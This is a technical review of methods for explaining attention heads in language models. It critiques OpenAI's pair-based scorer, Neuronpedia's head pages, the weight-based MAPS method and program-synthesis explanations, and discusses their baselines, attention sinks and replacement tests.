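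Overly broad explanations are also a problem for neurons and sparse autoencoder features. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad, but it can still get a high correlation under Bills and colleagues' procedure because most of the text doesn't contain "stop".

Hard negatives can expose flaws in an explanation that an ordinary sample of text would miss. In *HeadVis*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's tool, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends between places and people. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. The explanation "attends from countries to cities"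 would fit all five pairs in each sentence, so it would pick the right one only by chance, 20% of the time. It would probably score very well if the weak pairs were chosen at random.

Another head attends from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1", which the tokenizer splits off. Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt and found strong attention only for 1000 to 1986. They had not found this limit in the attention patterns or through their feature-level analysis. The years 1987 to 1999 would make good hard negatives, but nobody would have known to include them without testing the full range of years.

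Hard negatives test whether an explanation is precise enough, but testing whether it covers most of what the head does also requires a broad sample. When Luger and colleagues returned to ordinary text, many of the place head's examples didn't clearly fit the foreign-city pattern, and some weren't about places at all.

The five-and-five design also has poor coverage, because it never tests pairs of medium strength. If 1.33 were the maximum in the "Ralph" example, the pair at 0.49 would be too strong to count as weak, and in a longer text it would probably not be among the top five. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, a score for sparse autoencoder features, draws ten active examples from each of ten activation levels, plus 100 inactive ones, and reports balanced accuracy. A head scorer could sample pairs in the same way. But *eleuther_fuzz* highlights random tokens in its inactive examples, so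 many of them are probably easy too.

### Neuronpedia's explanations and head pages

Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting the parts of language models, offers OpenAI's attention head explainer with the default prompts. But the twenty recent explanations listed on its *oai_attention-head* page all describe sparse autoencoder features. Seventeen of these features come from the residual stream, which doesn't attend to anything, yet the explainer's template still makes each description begin with "attends".

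The explanations are often odd. Half of the twenty mention the start of the sequence, and in four, the start attends to something later, such as "entity beginnings such as the start of names or titles". This is impossible in these models because a token can't attend to later tokens. Scoring with hard negatives would expose such mistakes, but the list has no scores.

Features of an attention layer's output are a more natural use. Neuronpedia has one such feature from Gemma 2 2B with the explanation "attends to performance-related metrics from numerical specifications regarding vehicles", which also has no score. All eight heads in the layer contribute to the feature, with weights between 0.05 and 0.17, so even a correct explanation of it wouldn't explain any single head.

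Neuronpedia added pages for the heads themselves in June 2026. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced more than 36,000 of these pages across 37 models, built with Anthropic's tool. A page shows the tokens most prominent in the head's attention, along with excerpts in which the reader can hover over a token to see where the head attends. Readers can also search for heads by metric. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B-IT* offers four metrics for that model's 768 heads: an induction score, a previous-token score, the entropy of the attention (how widely it is spread) and the amount of self-attention. These are not explanation scores, because they don't involve a written explanation.

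A metric can only measure behaviour that someone has already defined. The induction score averages a head's attention over literal repeats, but Luger and colleagues found a head that, at "gleam", attends to the line break after the rhyming word "dream". This head continues a pattern of sounds, which the induction score doesn't include. They understood another head only loosely, and noted that if they had a text description of it, they or a grader model could test every example in the dataset against that description. OpenAI's scorer was built to run this kind of test, and the head pages now supply the examples it would need.

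Nobody seems to have published the distribution of these AUC scores over all the heads of a model, so there is also no evidence on whether they change with model size. The Ecosyste.ms entry *openai/transformer-debugger*, which reproduces the project's description, lists released data that include the excerpts on which each head was most active, but it lists no set of scores. The software generates and scores explanations through OpenAI's API, according to *Activation Server*, the notes for the tool's backend.

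The number of answers needed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Scoring one explanation per head would take 1,440 one-token answers for GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and 12,000 for GPT-2 XL. Using 20 strong pairs, 20 random weak pairs and 20 hard ones for each head would take six times as many. Reporting separate AUCs for the random and hard pairs would show which heads have explanations that pass only the easy test.

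## Describing heads from their weights

Every explanation discussed so far depends on the text the researcher ran through the subject model. A head that continues rhymes, for example, would look inactive on text without rhymes. MAPS, the method in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024), avoids this problem by describing a head from its weights alone. It covers only the value-output part of a head, so it can show what the head would write if it attended to "France", but not whether it would attend to "France" in a particular sentence.

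### A score for every pair of tokens

MAPS multiplies a head's two value-output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, into one, $W_{VO}$, and applies it to a token's embedding instead of the residual vector. Multiplying the result by the output embeddings then scores every token in the vocabulary. For all input tokens at once, this is

$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U .$$

$E$ has one row for each token's input embedding, and $U$ has one column for each token's output embedding. The row of $M$ for "France" ranks all possible next tokens by how strongly the head promotes them when it attends to "France".

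Here is an invented example with two-dimensional vectors. The input embeddings are (1, 0) for "France", (0, 1) for "Egypt" and (1, 1) for "Chile". The head's $W_{VO}$ has rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), so it turns these embeddings into (3, 0), (1, 2) and (4, 2). With output embeddings of (2, −1) for "Paris", (−1, 3) for "Cairo" and (1, 0) for "Santiago", this part of $M$ is:

| | Paris | Cairo | Santiago |
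|---|---|---|---|
| France | **6** | −3 | 3 |
| Egypt | 0 | **5** | 1 |
| Chile | **6** | 2 | 4 |

The head gets France and Egypt right but prefers Paris to Santiago for Chile.

In a running model, earlier layers change the embeddings before a head receives them. Elhelo and Geva partly allow for this by passing the embeddings through the model's first feed-forward block. They skip that step for heads in the first layer, which run before the block, and for Llama-3.1 70B, where they got better results without it.

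$M$ records direction, unlike the strength measure in OpenAI's pair-based scorer. Some heads suppress particular words, and Elhelo and Geva find these heads by ranking the entries of $-M$ instead of $M$.

### Relation scores

To measure what a head does, Elhelo and Geva compiled lists of token pairs for 20 relations in four categories. The algorithmic relations include copying a word and giving its first letter. The others cover knowledge (country to capital), grammar and word meaning (adjective to comparative) and translation into French and Spanish. For a relation $R$ with a set of pairs $D_R$, the relation score is

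$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (s,t) \text{ in } D_R \text{ with } t \text{ among the top } k \text{ tokens in row } s}{\text{number of pairs in } D_R}.$$

The head in the example scores 2/3 with $k = 1$ and 1 with $k = 2$, because Santiago ranks second for Chile. Elhelo and Geva mostly used $k = 10$ for GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and the two Pythia models. They used $k = 25$ for the two Llama-3.1 models, whose larger vocabulary has more ways to write the same word. For copying, they used stricter values of $k = 1$ and $k = 3$.

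A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. GPT-2 XL has 43 country-capital pairs, so a head needs only seven of them. This is a generous use of "implement", but the threshold is still far above chance, because a random ranking would put a given token in the top 10 of about 50,000 only 0.02% of the time.

### Random weights and constant answers

A random ranking is too easy a baseline, though. Related words have similar embeddings, so a matrix with no function might still map "high" to somewhere near "higher". To check this, Elhelo and Geva replaced every head's $W_{VO}$ with random numbers with the same average and spread as the trained weights in that layer. In five of the six models, none of the random matrices passed the 15% threshold for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of the 1,200 passed, compared with 250 trained heads. If trained heads with no function passed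 as often as random matrices, they would make up about 2% of the 250.

Elhelo and Geva note that this comparison would also have allowed a lower threshold. They kept 15% so that a head had to cover a substantial share of a relation's pairs.

A trained head might promote the same tokens whatever it attends to, and random matrices can't stand in for this kind of useless head. If the top ten tokens in every row were the same ten capitals, the head would get 10 of the 43 pairs right, a score of 23%, without connecting any country to its own capital. The noun-to-pronoun relation is more vulnerable to this problem because it has only a few possible answers. A head that always promotes "he", "she", "it" and "they" could score close to 100%, much as a scorer can earn points by answering "active" every time.

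This objection doesn't apply to the best heads. The top country-to-capital head in GPT-2 XL scores 0.98, which no constant answer could reach. The objection is plausible for heads near the threshold, because Elhelo and Geva also found that heads in later layers tend to map the vocabulary onto a smaller set of tokens. They don't report a test with shuffled pairs, such as France with Cairo and Egypt with Santiago, which would easily settle the question. A head that always promotes capitals would keep its score on the shuffled pairs, while a head that maps each country to its own capital would lose nearly all of it.

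### Checks on the running model

A head might never perform the function its weights suggest, so Elhelo and Geva ran the models to test their scores. They used prompts such as "This is a document about England", took each head's output at "England" and checked whether "London" was among the top $k$ tokens it promoted. Repeating this for every pair gave them a second relation score, based on behaviour. They then calculated the correlation between the two scores over all the heads in a model, once with each head forced to attend only to the word itself and once with its normal attention.

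| Relation | GPT-2 XL, forced / normal | Pythia 6.9B, forced / normal | Llama-3.1 8B, forced / normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.98 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| Word to antonym | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.86 |
| Name copying | 0.97 / 0.70 | 0.94 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Word to last letter | 0.61 / 0.20 | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.67 / 0.36 |

The correlations with forced attention are less impressive than they look, because both scores apply the same matrix to the same word and can differ mainly because of what earlier layers did to the word's vector. Normal attention is a harder test, and the correlations there are still good for most relations. The weak results for last letters in GPT-2 XL are unsurprising, since no head in that model scores above 0.05 for that relation, which leaves little to correlate.

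Head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small shows why normal attention can lower the agreement between a head's weights and its behaviour. Based on its weights, the head has a relation score of 0.88 for copying names. Its behaviour scored only 0.23 on the prompt "This is a document about …", but 0.92 on a prompt that listed examples of copied names. The weights correctly showed that the head could copy names, but whether it did so depended on the prompt.

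MAPS builds its pairs from single-token words. Elhelo and Geva repeated the correlations in three models with source words that the tokenizer splits, to check whether the scores carry over to longer names. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the new correlation was higher than the single-token one or within 0.05 of it.

The second experiment was an ablation. For each relation, Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of prompts such as "The capital of France is". They then removed the same number of randomly chosen other heads, and also tested whether removing the relation's heads harmed control tasks based on other relations. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

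| Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing relation heads | After removing random heads | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Object to category | 75 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.90, 0.87 |
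| Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

For each of the ten relations tested in this model, removing the relation's heads cut accuracy by at least 32% of its original value, while removing random heads cut it by at most 13%.

The random heads could come from any layer, whereas relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. The control tasks are therefore needed to check whether removing 75 heads from those layers damaged the model in general. For capitals it didn't, since accuracy on the control tasks stayed the same. The comparative heads look less specialised, because without them the model also lost almost a third of its accuracy on other tasks.

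The ablation supports the ranking of heads more than it supports the 15% threshold. Elhelo and Geva removed heads in order of score, starting with the highest. They included any head that scored above zero, up to a limit of 150 in Pythia 12B. For country to capital, they removed 75 heads from that model, but only 31 of them pass the threshold.

Results for the other models are mostly similar but less clear. In Pythia 6.9B, removing the relation's heads cut accuracy on comparatives to zero, but removing random heads also cut it by 51%. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing 118 heads cut accuracy on capitals by 66%, but removing all 154 heads with a pronoun score above zero had no effect on pronouns. So the model must have another way to find the answer, perhaps through heads that MAPS doesn't recognise or through its feed-forward blocks.

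### Heads with several functions, by model

Many heads pass the threshold for relations in more than one category. Elhelo and Geva report that the share of such heads generally falls as models get larger:

| Subject model | Relations tested | Share of classified heads in several categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 18 | 38% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 18 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 15 | 20% |
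| Pythia 12B | 15 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 19 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 19 | 11% |

Llama-3.1 8B is an exception to the pattern, because it has a lower share than Pythia 12B despite being smaller. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the cause may be grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. They found that heads in the same group often implement the same relations. Llama-3.1 70B also has grouped-query attention, so if the design lowers the share in the 8B model, it could do the same in the 70B model. The low share in the 70B model is the best evidence for an effect of size.

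The share does not fall with size within Pythia, where it is 20% at both sizes, or within Llama, where it is 11% at both, even though the larger Llama has nearly nine times as many parameters. The downward trend comes entirely from differences between families, which also differ in training data, tokenizers and the relations tested. Pythia was tested on fewer relations, so its heads had fewer chances to qualify for a second category. Only GPT-2 XL and Phi-2 used the same word pairs and the same $k$, and they differ too much in other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of size. The table therefore gives little reason to think that heads become more specialised as a model grows. It also counts only functions on the list of 20, and hand inspection can reveal others.

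The top score for how well a head implements a relation doesn't rise steadily with model size either. For country to capital, it is 0.98 in GPT-2 XL, 0.97 in both Pythia models, 0.49 in Llama-3.1 8B and 0.87 in Llama-3.1 70B.

### GPT-4o's descriptions

Relation scores can't reveal a function that nobody thought to list. Elhelo and Geva therefore also had GPT-4o describe what it saw in $M$. They couldn't show it billions of entries, and taking the highest ones would favour tokens with long embeddings and might cover only a handful of input tokens. They first looked for the tokens that a head amplifies most, measured by

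$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert e_t W_{VO}\rVert}{\lVert e_t\rVert}.$$

In the invented example, this value is 3.16 for "Chile", 3.00 for "France" and 2.24 for "Egypt". For each head, GPT-4o received the 30 tokens with the highest values, each with the five tokens that the head promotes most in response. It had to describe the inputs and the pattern linking them to the outputs, or answer "Unclear".

Some of the lists are easy to interpret. Head 11 in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B maps "weeks" to "months", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade", and GPT-4o described it as extending time periods into longer ones. Another head in the same model maps "Roosevelt" to years such as 1943 and 1941, and "Napoleon" to 1800. In GPT-2 XL, one head maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship".

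GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The rate was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads may prepare information for later layers in a form that doesn't correspond to output words. The low rate in early layers may therefore reflect a limit of the method, because those heads could have simple functions that $M$ can't express.

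The rule Elhelo and Geva used to identify negative answers may have lowered the rate. GPT-4o's output was sometimes a sentence stating that there was no pattern, so they counted any answer containing the letters "clear" as a negative. This would also reject a description of a head that promotes words about nuclear power, because "nuclear" contains those letters.

These percentages measure how often GPT-4o offered a description, so they differ from the scores in the earlier studies. Nobody used the descriptions to predict anything. A simple test would give a scorer the description and a new input token, and ask it to pick the head's real five-token list from five candidates. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

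### How often GPT-4o sees a pattern that isn't there

Elhelo and Geva checked the descriptions with human judges instead. Five graduate students fluent in English reviewed a random sample of 272 heads, 138 from Pythia 6.9B and 134 from GPT-2 XL. For each head, a judge saw the 30 tokens with their mappings, along with GPT-4o's description. Judges were told to look for a pattern first and then compare it with the description. A pattern counted only if it was apparent in at least 20 of the 30 mappings, and a pattern in the input tokens alone didn't count.

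For 80% of the heads, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. When the judges could see one, GPT-4o described a pattern 95% of the time, and they rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor. But in 87% of its errors, GPT-4o described a pattern that the judges couldn't see.

Elhelo and Geva don't give a false alarm rate, but these figures imply that GPT-4o described a pattern for about 36% of the heads that had no visible one. GPT-4o misjudged about 20 of every 100 heads. For about 17.4 of those it described a pattern that wasn't visible, and for the other 2.6 it missed one that was. Those 2.6 are 5% of the heads with visible patterns, so about 52 heads had a visible pattern and 48 did not, and 17.4 is about 36% of 48. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true rate could be a few points higher or lower.

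About half is a better estimate than 62% for the share of heads with a pattern a person could see. If GPT-4o finds 95% of the real patterns and also reports one for 36% of the heads that have none, a detection rate of 62% would mean that about 44% of heads have such a pattern. The share in the judges' sample was 52%.

The judges' answers may also be too favourable to GPT-4o, because they could see its description. A description such as "Words related to protection and resistance" can make a loose list look coherent to someone who would otherwise have seen no pattern in it. Hiding the description until the judge had answered the first question would have removed this influence. Elhelo and Geva don't report how often two judges agreed about the same head.

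The more direct test is to give GPT-4o lists built to contain no pattern. Elhelo and Geva ran random matrices through the relation scores but not, as far as the paper reports, through the description step. Random matrices would be a reasonable start, though the five tokens closest to a random vector may still include variants such as "water" and "Water", which GPT-4o could describe. A better control would take each of the 30 rows from a different trained head. Each row would look realistic, but the rows would have no common function, so GPT-4o should nearly always answer "Unclear". A few hundred such lists would be enough to estimate the false alarm rate.

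Shuffling the outputs within one head's list would instead test whether the description depends on which input goes with which output. For example, one head in Pythia 6.9B maps "periodontal" to "dental" and "retinal" to "eye". If these outputs were swapped, the description "medical terms to related medical terms" would still seem to fit. The time-period head's description would fit less well after shuffling, because "years" to "month" contradicts it.

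The detection rate also depends on the explainer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) automatically described single weights and found one model call per weight too noisy, so it took the best of 100 candidate explanations. The share of weights counted as interpretable differed by up to about 30 percentage points between the explainers GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but all three ranked the subject models in the same order. By analogy, the difference between early and middle layers is probably more reliable than the overall figure of 62%, which comes from a single explainer.

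Later work has combined weights with text. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, split the matrices of each head in Llama 3.2-1B into singular vectors. These are directions the head reads from or writes to, ordered by how strongly it acts on them. An explainer described the three strongest reading directions of each kind from text that activated them, and a scorer used the descriptions to predict which other texts would activate them. The method also covers the query-key part of the head, which MAPS leaves out. In one head, the explainer linked a query direction to festivals and the matching key direction to holidays and seasonal events. Removing that pair of directions weakened the head's attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween".

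The descriptions of those two directions got F1 scores of 0.96 and 1.00. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, and random predictions would score 0.143. Many other directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues use ablations as evidence that the directions are meaningful. They do not count even the high scores as evidence, because explainers also produce plausible descriptions of random features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem for whole models with random weights.

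Another check is to compare descriptions from weights with descriptions from activity. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) did this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It labelled heads using the singular vectors of their value-output matrices, without any images, and many of the labels matched those from TextSpan, a method based on how heads respond to images. Where the two disagree, the label from the weights may be more accurate, because TextSpan can mislabel a head if the image collection lacks that head's concept. The same comparison on GPT-2 XL would show whether heads that GPT-4o can describe from their weights also get high scores from OpenAI's pair-based scorer.

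## Describing heads as short programs

MAPS shows what a head would output if it attended to a given word. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) instead describes which tokens a head attends to. Its explainer writes a short Python program rather than a sentence. The program takes a text and returns a complete attention pattern, which the researchers compare with the head's real pattern number by number.

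They did this for every head in BERT-base, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. The last three are decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In BERT, tokens can also attend to later ones.

### Writing a program for a head

Hayes and colleagues ran TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, through each model and recorded the attention weights. For each head, the explainer (Claude Sonnet 4) received a summary of about 4,000 tokens listing pairs of tokens and their weights. One summary, for a head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, includes a sentence that ends "Lily said with a smile." The final full stop gives 0.968 of its attention to itself, and "everywhere" gives almost all of its own attention to itself. A program that makes every token attend to itself would fit this head well.

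The researchers ran each program on real text and showed the explainer the program's best and worst results. The explainer then revised the program once, and the researchers kept whichever version did better on held-out stories. The project used fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and cost about $150. It produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models.

*Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, gives three examples of such code. In one program, each token attends to the next one. Another runs a grammar parser and links each word to the words that depend on it. The third spreads a token's attention evenly over the punctuation marks that follow it. In all three, tokens attend to later tokens, so the programs suit BERT but not the decoders.

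### Intersection over union

The score for a program is its intersection over union (IoU). If the head gives a pair of tokens the attention weight $a_{i,j}$ and the program gives it $p_{i,j}$, then

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum\min(a_{i,j},\,p_{i,j})}{\sum\max(a_{i,j},\,p_{i,j})},$$

where both sums run over all pairs of tokens.

The "Ralph" example has three tokens. The weights from "R" are the same as before, and the weights from " laughed" are new. Both sets are invented. In one program, name fragments attend to the full name and all other tokens attend to themselves. In the other, every token attends to the first token.

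| From | Head's weights on " Ralph", " laughed", "R" | Name program | Overlap | First-token program | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Ralph" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.000 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.000 |
| " laughed" | 0.700, 0.300, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.300 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.700 |
| "R" | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.665 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.665 |

The numerator of the formula is the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller weights. It is 1.965 for the name program and 2.365 for the first-token program. Each pattern's weights add up to 3, so the numerator and denominator add up to 6. The name program therefore has an IoU of 1.965/4.035, or 0.49, and the first-token program has an IoU of 2.365/3.635, or 0.65. The name program scores lower because the head's default behaviour at " laughed" counts as much as its special behaviour at "R".

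If a program places an average share $m$ of each token's attention correctly, its IoU is $m/(2-m)$. An IoU of 0.61 means the program places about 76% of the attention correctly.

### What code gains and loses

A program gives the same answer every time, and no scorer model has to judge whether "approximate range" covers a particular phrase. Anyone can run the program on new text to look for failures. Researchers can also put it into the subject model in place of the head's own attention weights and see whether the model still works. This replaces only half of the head, because the value-output part stays unchanged.

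Unlike a verbal description, a program must specify exact amounts of attention. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and occasionally attends to the previous noun. The sentence "attends to the first token and sometimes to the previous noun" is correct. A program that splits attention equally between the two has the right tokens, but its IoU is only about 0.33 wherever the head doesn't attend to the noun.

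Some patterns are also easier to describe in words than in code. A language model can judge which tokens are "golf-related", but a program would need a list of golf terms. The explainer's programs could call spaCy and NLTK, two language-processing libraries. A program that calls spaCy's parser may be short only because a second trained model does the parsing.

### Scores in four models

Hayes and colleagues report two scores for each head. One is for the "intended" program, which the explainer wrote for that head. The other is for the "best" program, the highest-scoring one in the library. The main text and the appendix give different means:

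| Subject model | Heads | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Intended program, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 0.79 | not given | not run |

BERT did worse than the decoders. Hayes and colleagues suggest that attention in both directions is more complicated and harder to capture in a program.

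The paper doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of means, which could come from different runs or different versions of the library. The figure for Llama-3.2-3B is the most doubtful. The appendix describes that model's scores as "generally moderate" compared with the high-confidence matches in GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with the highest mean of the three. The abstract also gives 70% as the highest median for any model. A mean of 0.79 with a median of 0.70 or less is possible only if many heads in the upper half have nearly perfect programs.

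The best programs easily beat three baselines. In the first, each token attends only to one randomly chosen token. In the second, every token attends to the same random position, and in the third, each token spreads its attention evenly. The first baseline is extremely weak. On a 200-token text, choosing randomly among the permitted tokens would give an IoU of about 0.015, whatever the head's attention pattern.

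### Choosing the best of the library

The program that the explainer wrote for a head was almost never the best one for it. A program written for a different head was better for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 Small (all but six of 144) and 99.9% in TinyLlama (all but one of 704). If the best program for each head were picked at random from those written for its model, an average of one head per model would be matched with its own program.

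Near-copies in the library could explain some of these cases, since one first-token program can score slightly higher than another. They can't explain the rise from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama, where most of the intended programs described their heads poorly even though the explainer had seen the heads' attention.

The intended program's score measures how well the explainer described a head. The best program's score measures how closely the head matches the best-fitting program in a large collection. It can't be lower than the intended program's score, because the collection includes the intended program.

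When a head's score comes from the best program in a library, the baseline should also be the best of equally many candidates. Luck inflates the best of many scores, but only slightly here, because each score covers many tokens. If the scores had a standard error of 0.01, picking the best of 1,664 equally good programs would add about 0.03. The bigger problem is that many heads have simple patterns, and a large library is bound to contain most simple patterns.

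A fair baseline would be a library of programs written without looking at any head. It could contain "attend to the first token", "attend to the previous token", "attend to yourself", "attend evenly" and a few dozen mixtures of these. Each head's score would be that of its best-fitting program. If this library had a mean IoU of 0.55 in GPT-2, the explainer's programs would have improved on it by only 0.06.

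*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a more general check, running the same method on randomised versions of the model and using those scores as the null distribution. For program synthesis, the search through the library would have to be repeated on the randomised models. Attention in a freshly initialised transformer is usually close to even, so the "attend evenly" program could get an IoU near 1 for heads that have learned nothing. A high IoU shows that a head's pattern is easy to reproduce, but the head may not do anything useful.

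### Heads that attend to the first token

The most important missing baseline is a single program that always attends to the first token. Many heads do this by default, a pattern known as an attention sink. In a 200-token text, a random position is the first token only 1 time in 200, so the random-position baseline scores close to zero on these heads.

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) found that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 Small went to the first token on average, and over 97% in some heads. With $m$ = 0.57, the formula gives an IoU of 0.40. This is the minimum for the mean over heads, because the mean IoU is higher when attention to the first token varies between heads. For example, one head at 97% and one at 17% have the same average attention as two at 57%, but their mean IoU is 0.52. The maximum is 0.57, which would require every head to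 give the first token all of its attention or none. If TinyStories produces similar attention, one line of code would have a mean IoU between 0.40 and 0.57 in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.61 or 0.69 for the best of the whole library.

Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that first-token programs fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads well, and that many high-scoring programs aren't very complex. They add that programs in this group may treat other tokens differently. Those differences could be the most interesting part of a head, but they hardly affect the IoU.

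For example, a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). The vector it copies from the marker is shorter than any other token's, so the head writes very little by default. If 2% of tokens follow an apostrophe, a program that always attends to the marker would have an IoU of about 0.96, even though it misses the only case in which the head writes much. The complete "if apostrophe, else first" program would score only about 0.04 higher.

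Researchers could fix this by leaving out attention to the first token and rescaling the rest, or by weighting each pair by the length of the vector it copies, as OpenAI's measure of strength does. Either change would probably lower the scores a lot, but they would better reflect what the head does.

### Replacing heads with programs

The replacement tests don't depend on IoU in the same way, because they measure whether the subject model still works. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads from highest IoU to lowest and measured the increase in perplexity on TinyStories. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised it by as little as 16% on average.

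They compared this with two controls. In the wrong-category control, each head received a random program from a different group, such as a syntactic program for a first-token head. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had been replaced. In the zero-ablation control, they set the head's output to zero, which did less damage than the wrong programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing did more damage than the best-fit programs at every level, but in TinyLlama there was no visible difference between the two until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed.

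The wrong-category control is a weak test, because a program can beat it just by keeping a first-token head's output small. Such a head normally writes almost nothing to the residual stream, and making it attend elsewhere forces it to add unwanted vectors. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, in the layers tested, moving a head's sink attention onto the last 64 tokens did more harm than switching the head off.

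Zero-ablation is the more informative control. Hayes and colleagues sensibly suggest that the TinyLlama result arose because the first heads they replaced were largely attention sinks that the model could almost do without. For the other two models, where the programs did beat zero-ablation, replacing the same heads with "always attend to the first token" would be a useful third control, because it would show whether the rest of the code contributed anything.

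Programs with higher IoU also caused smaller increases in perplexity. Part of this correlation would appear even if the programs' details were irrelevant, because attention sinks have high IoU and are the safest heads to alter. Comparing several programs for the same head would avoid this problem.

### Question answering

Hayes and colleagues then tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, physical and social common sense, and cause and effect. They report that programs could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy. They conclude that the method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads.

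This conclusion is too strong. Deleting the heads worked about as well as replacing them with programs until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Over most of the range in question, these tests therefore can't distinguish a program that captures a head's role from no head at all. Each test also had only 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

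Replacing heads with wrong-category programs did show that the tests can detect serious damage. With a quarter of its heads replaced this way, Llama-3.2-3B scored 28% on HellaSwag and 48% on PIQA, where guessing would score 25% and 50%.

The evidence for the programs is better in Llama-3.2-3B. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted heads from the same model according to how much attention they gave the first token on each input. They could remove only about 8% before accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, changed by more than 1%. The test and the choice of heads were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that 30% to 40% of this model's heads can't all be idle. Their results for OLMo-2 models also suggest that heads that attend mostly to the first token aren't necessarily idle.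 In the 7-billion-parameter base model, they could remove just 0.4% of heads when they chose them by first-token attention, compared with 8.3% when they chose heads with small outputs.

The choice of text is another limitation. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head that is dormant on Wikipedia articles but active on code from GitHub. Deleting it hardly affects the model's predictions on Wikipedia but clearly harms them on the code. On children's stories, such a head might look like an attention sink and get a first-token program with an excellent score. None of the six question sets tests programming, so the replacement tests would probably miss the mistake too.

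### Why IoU might rise with size

The mean IoU of the best programs rises from GPT-2 Small to TinyLlama to Llama-3.2-3B. In contrast, GPT-4's explanations scored lower in the larger GPT-2 and Pythia models. Hayes and colleagues hypothesise that larger models have more heads, so each head has a narrower function that is easier to write as a program.

The paper's own results don't fit this explanation well. Llama-3.2-3B has fewer heads than TinyLlama (672 against 704) but a higher mean score. The appendix reports that a narrow set of recurring programs dominates nearly all of Llama-3.2-3B's layers. If its heads were specialised for many different jobs, one would expect a wide variety of winning programs.

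Attention sinks offer a simpler explanation. Barbero and colleagues measured how many heads in three Llama 3.1 models give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. Any such head would have an IoU of at least 0.67 with the first-token program. Even if every other head scored zero, the mean for that one program would rise with size:

| Subject model | Heads | Share above 80% | Minimum mean IoU of the first-token program |
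|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% | 0.52 |

Barbero and colleagues argue that larger models need stronger sinks because repeated attention blurs the differences between tokens, and a head that attends to the first token contributes little to this blurring. If so, IoU could rise because more heads are idle more of the time, which is nearly the opposite of each head having a clearer function.

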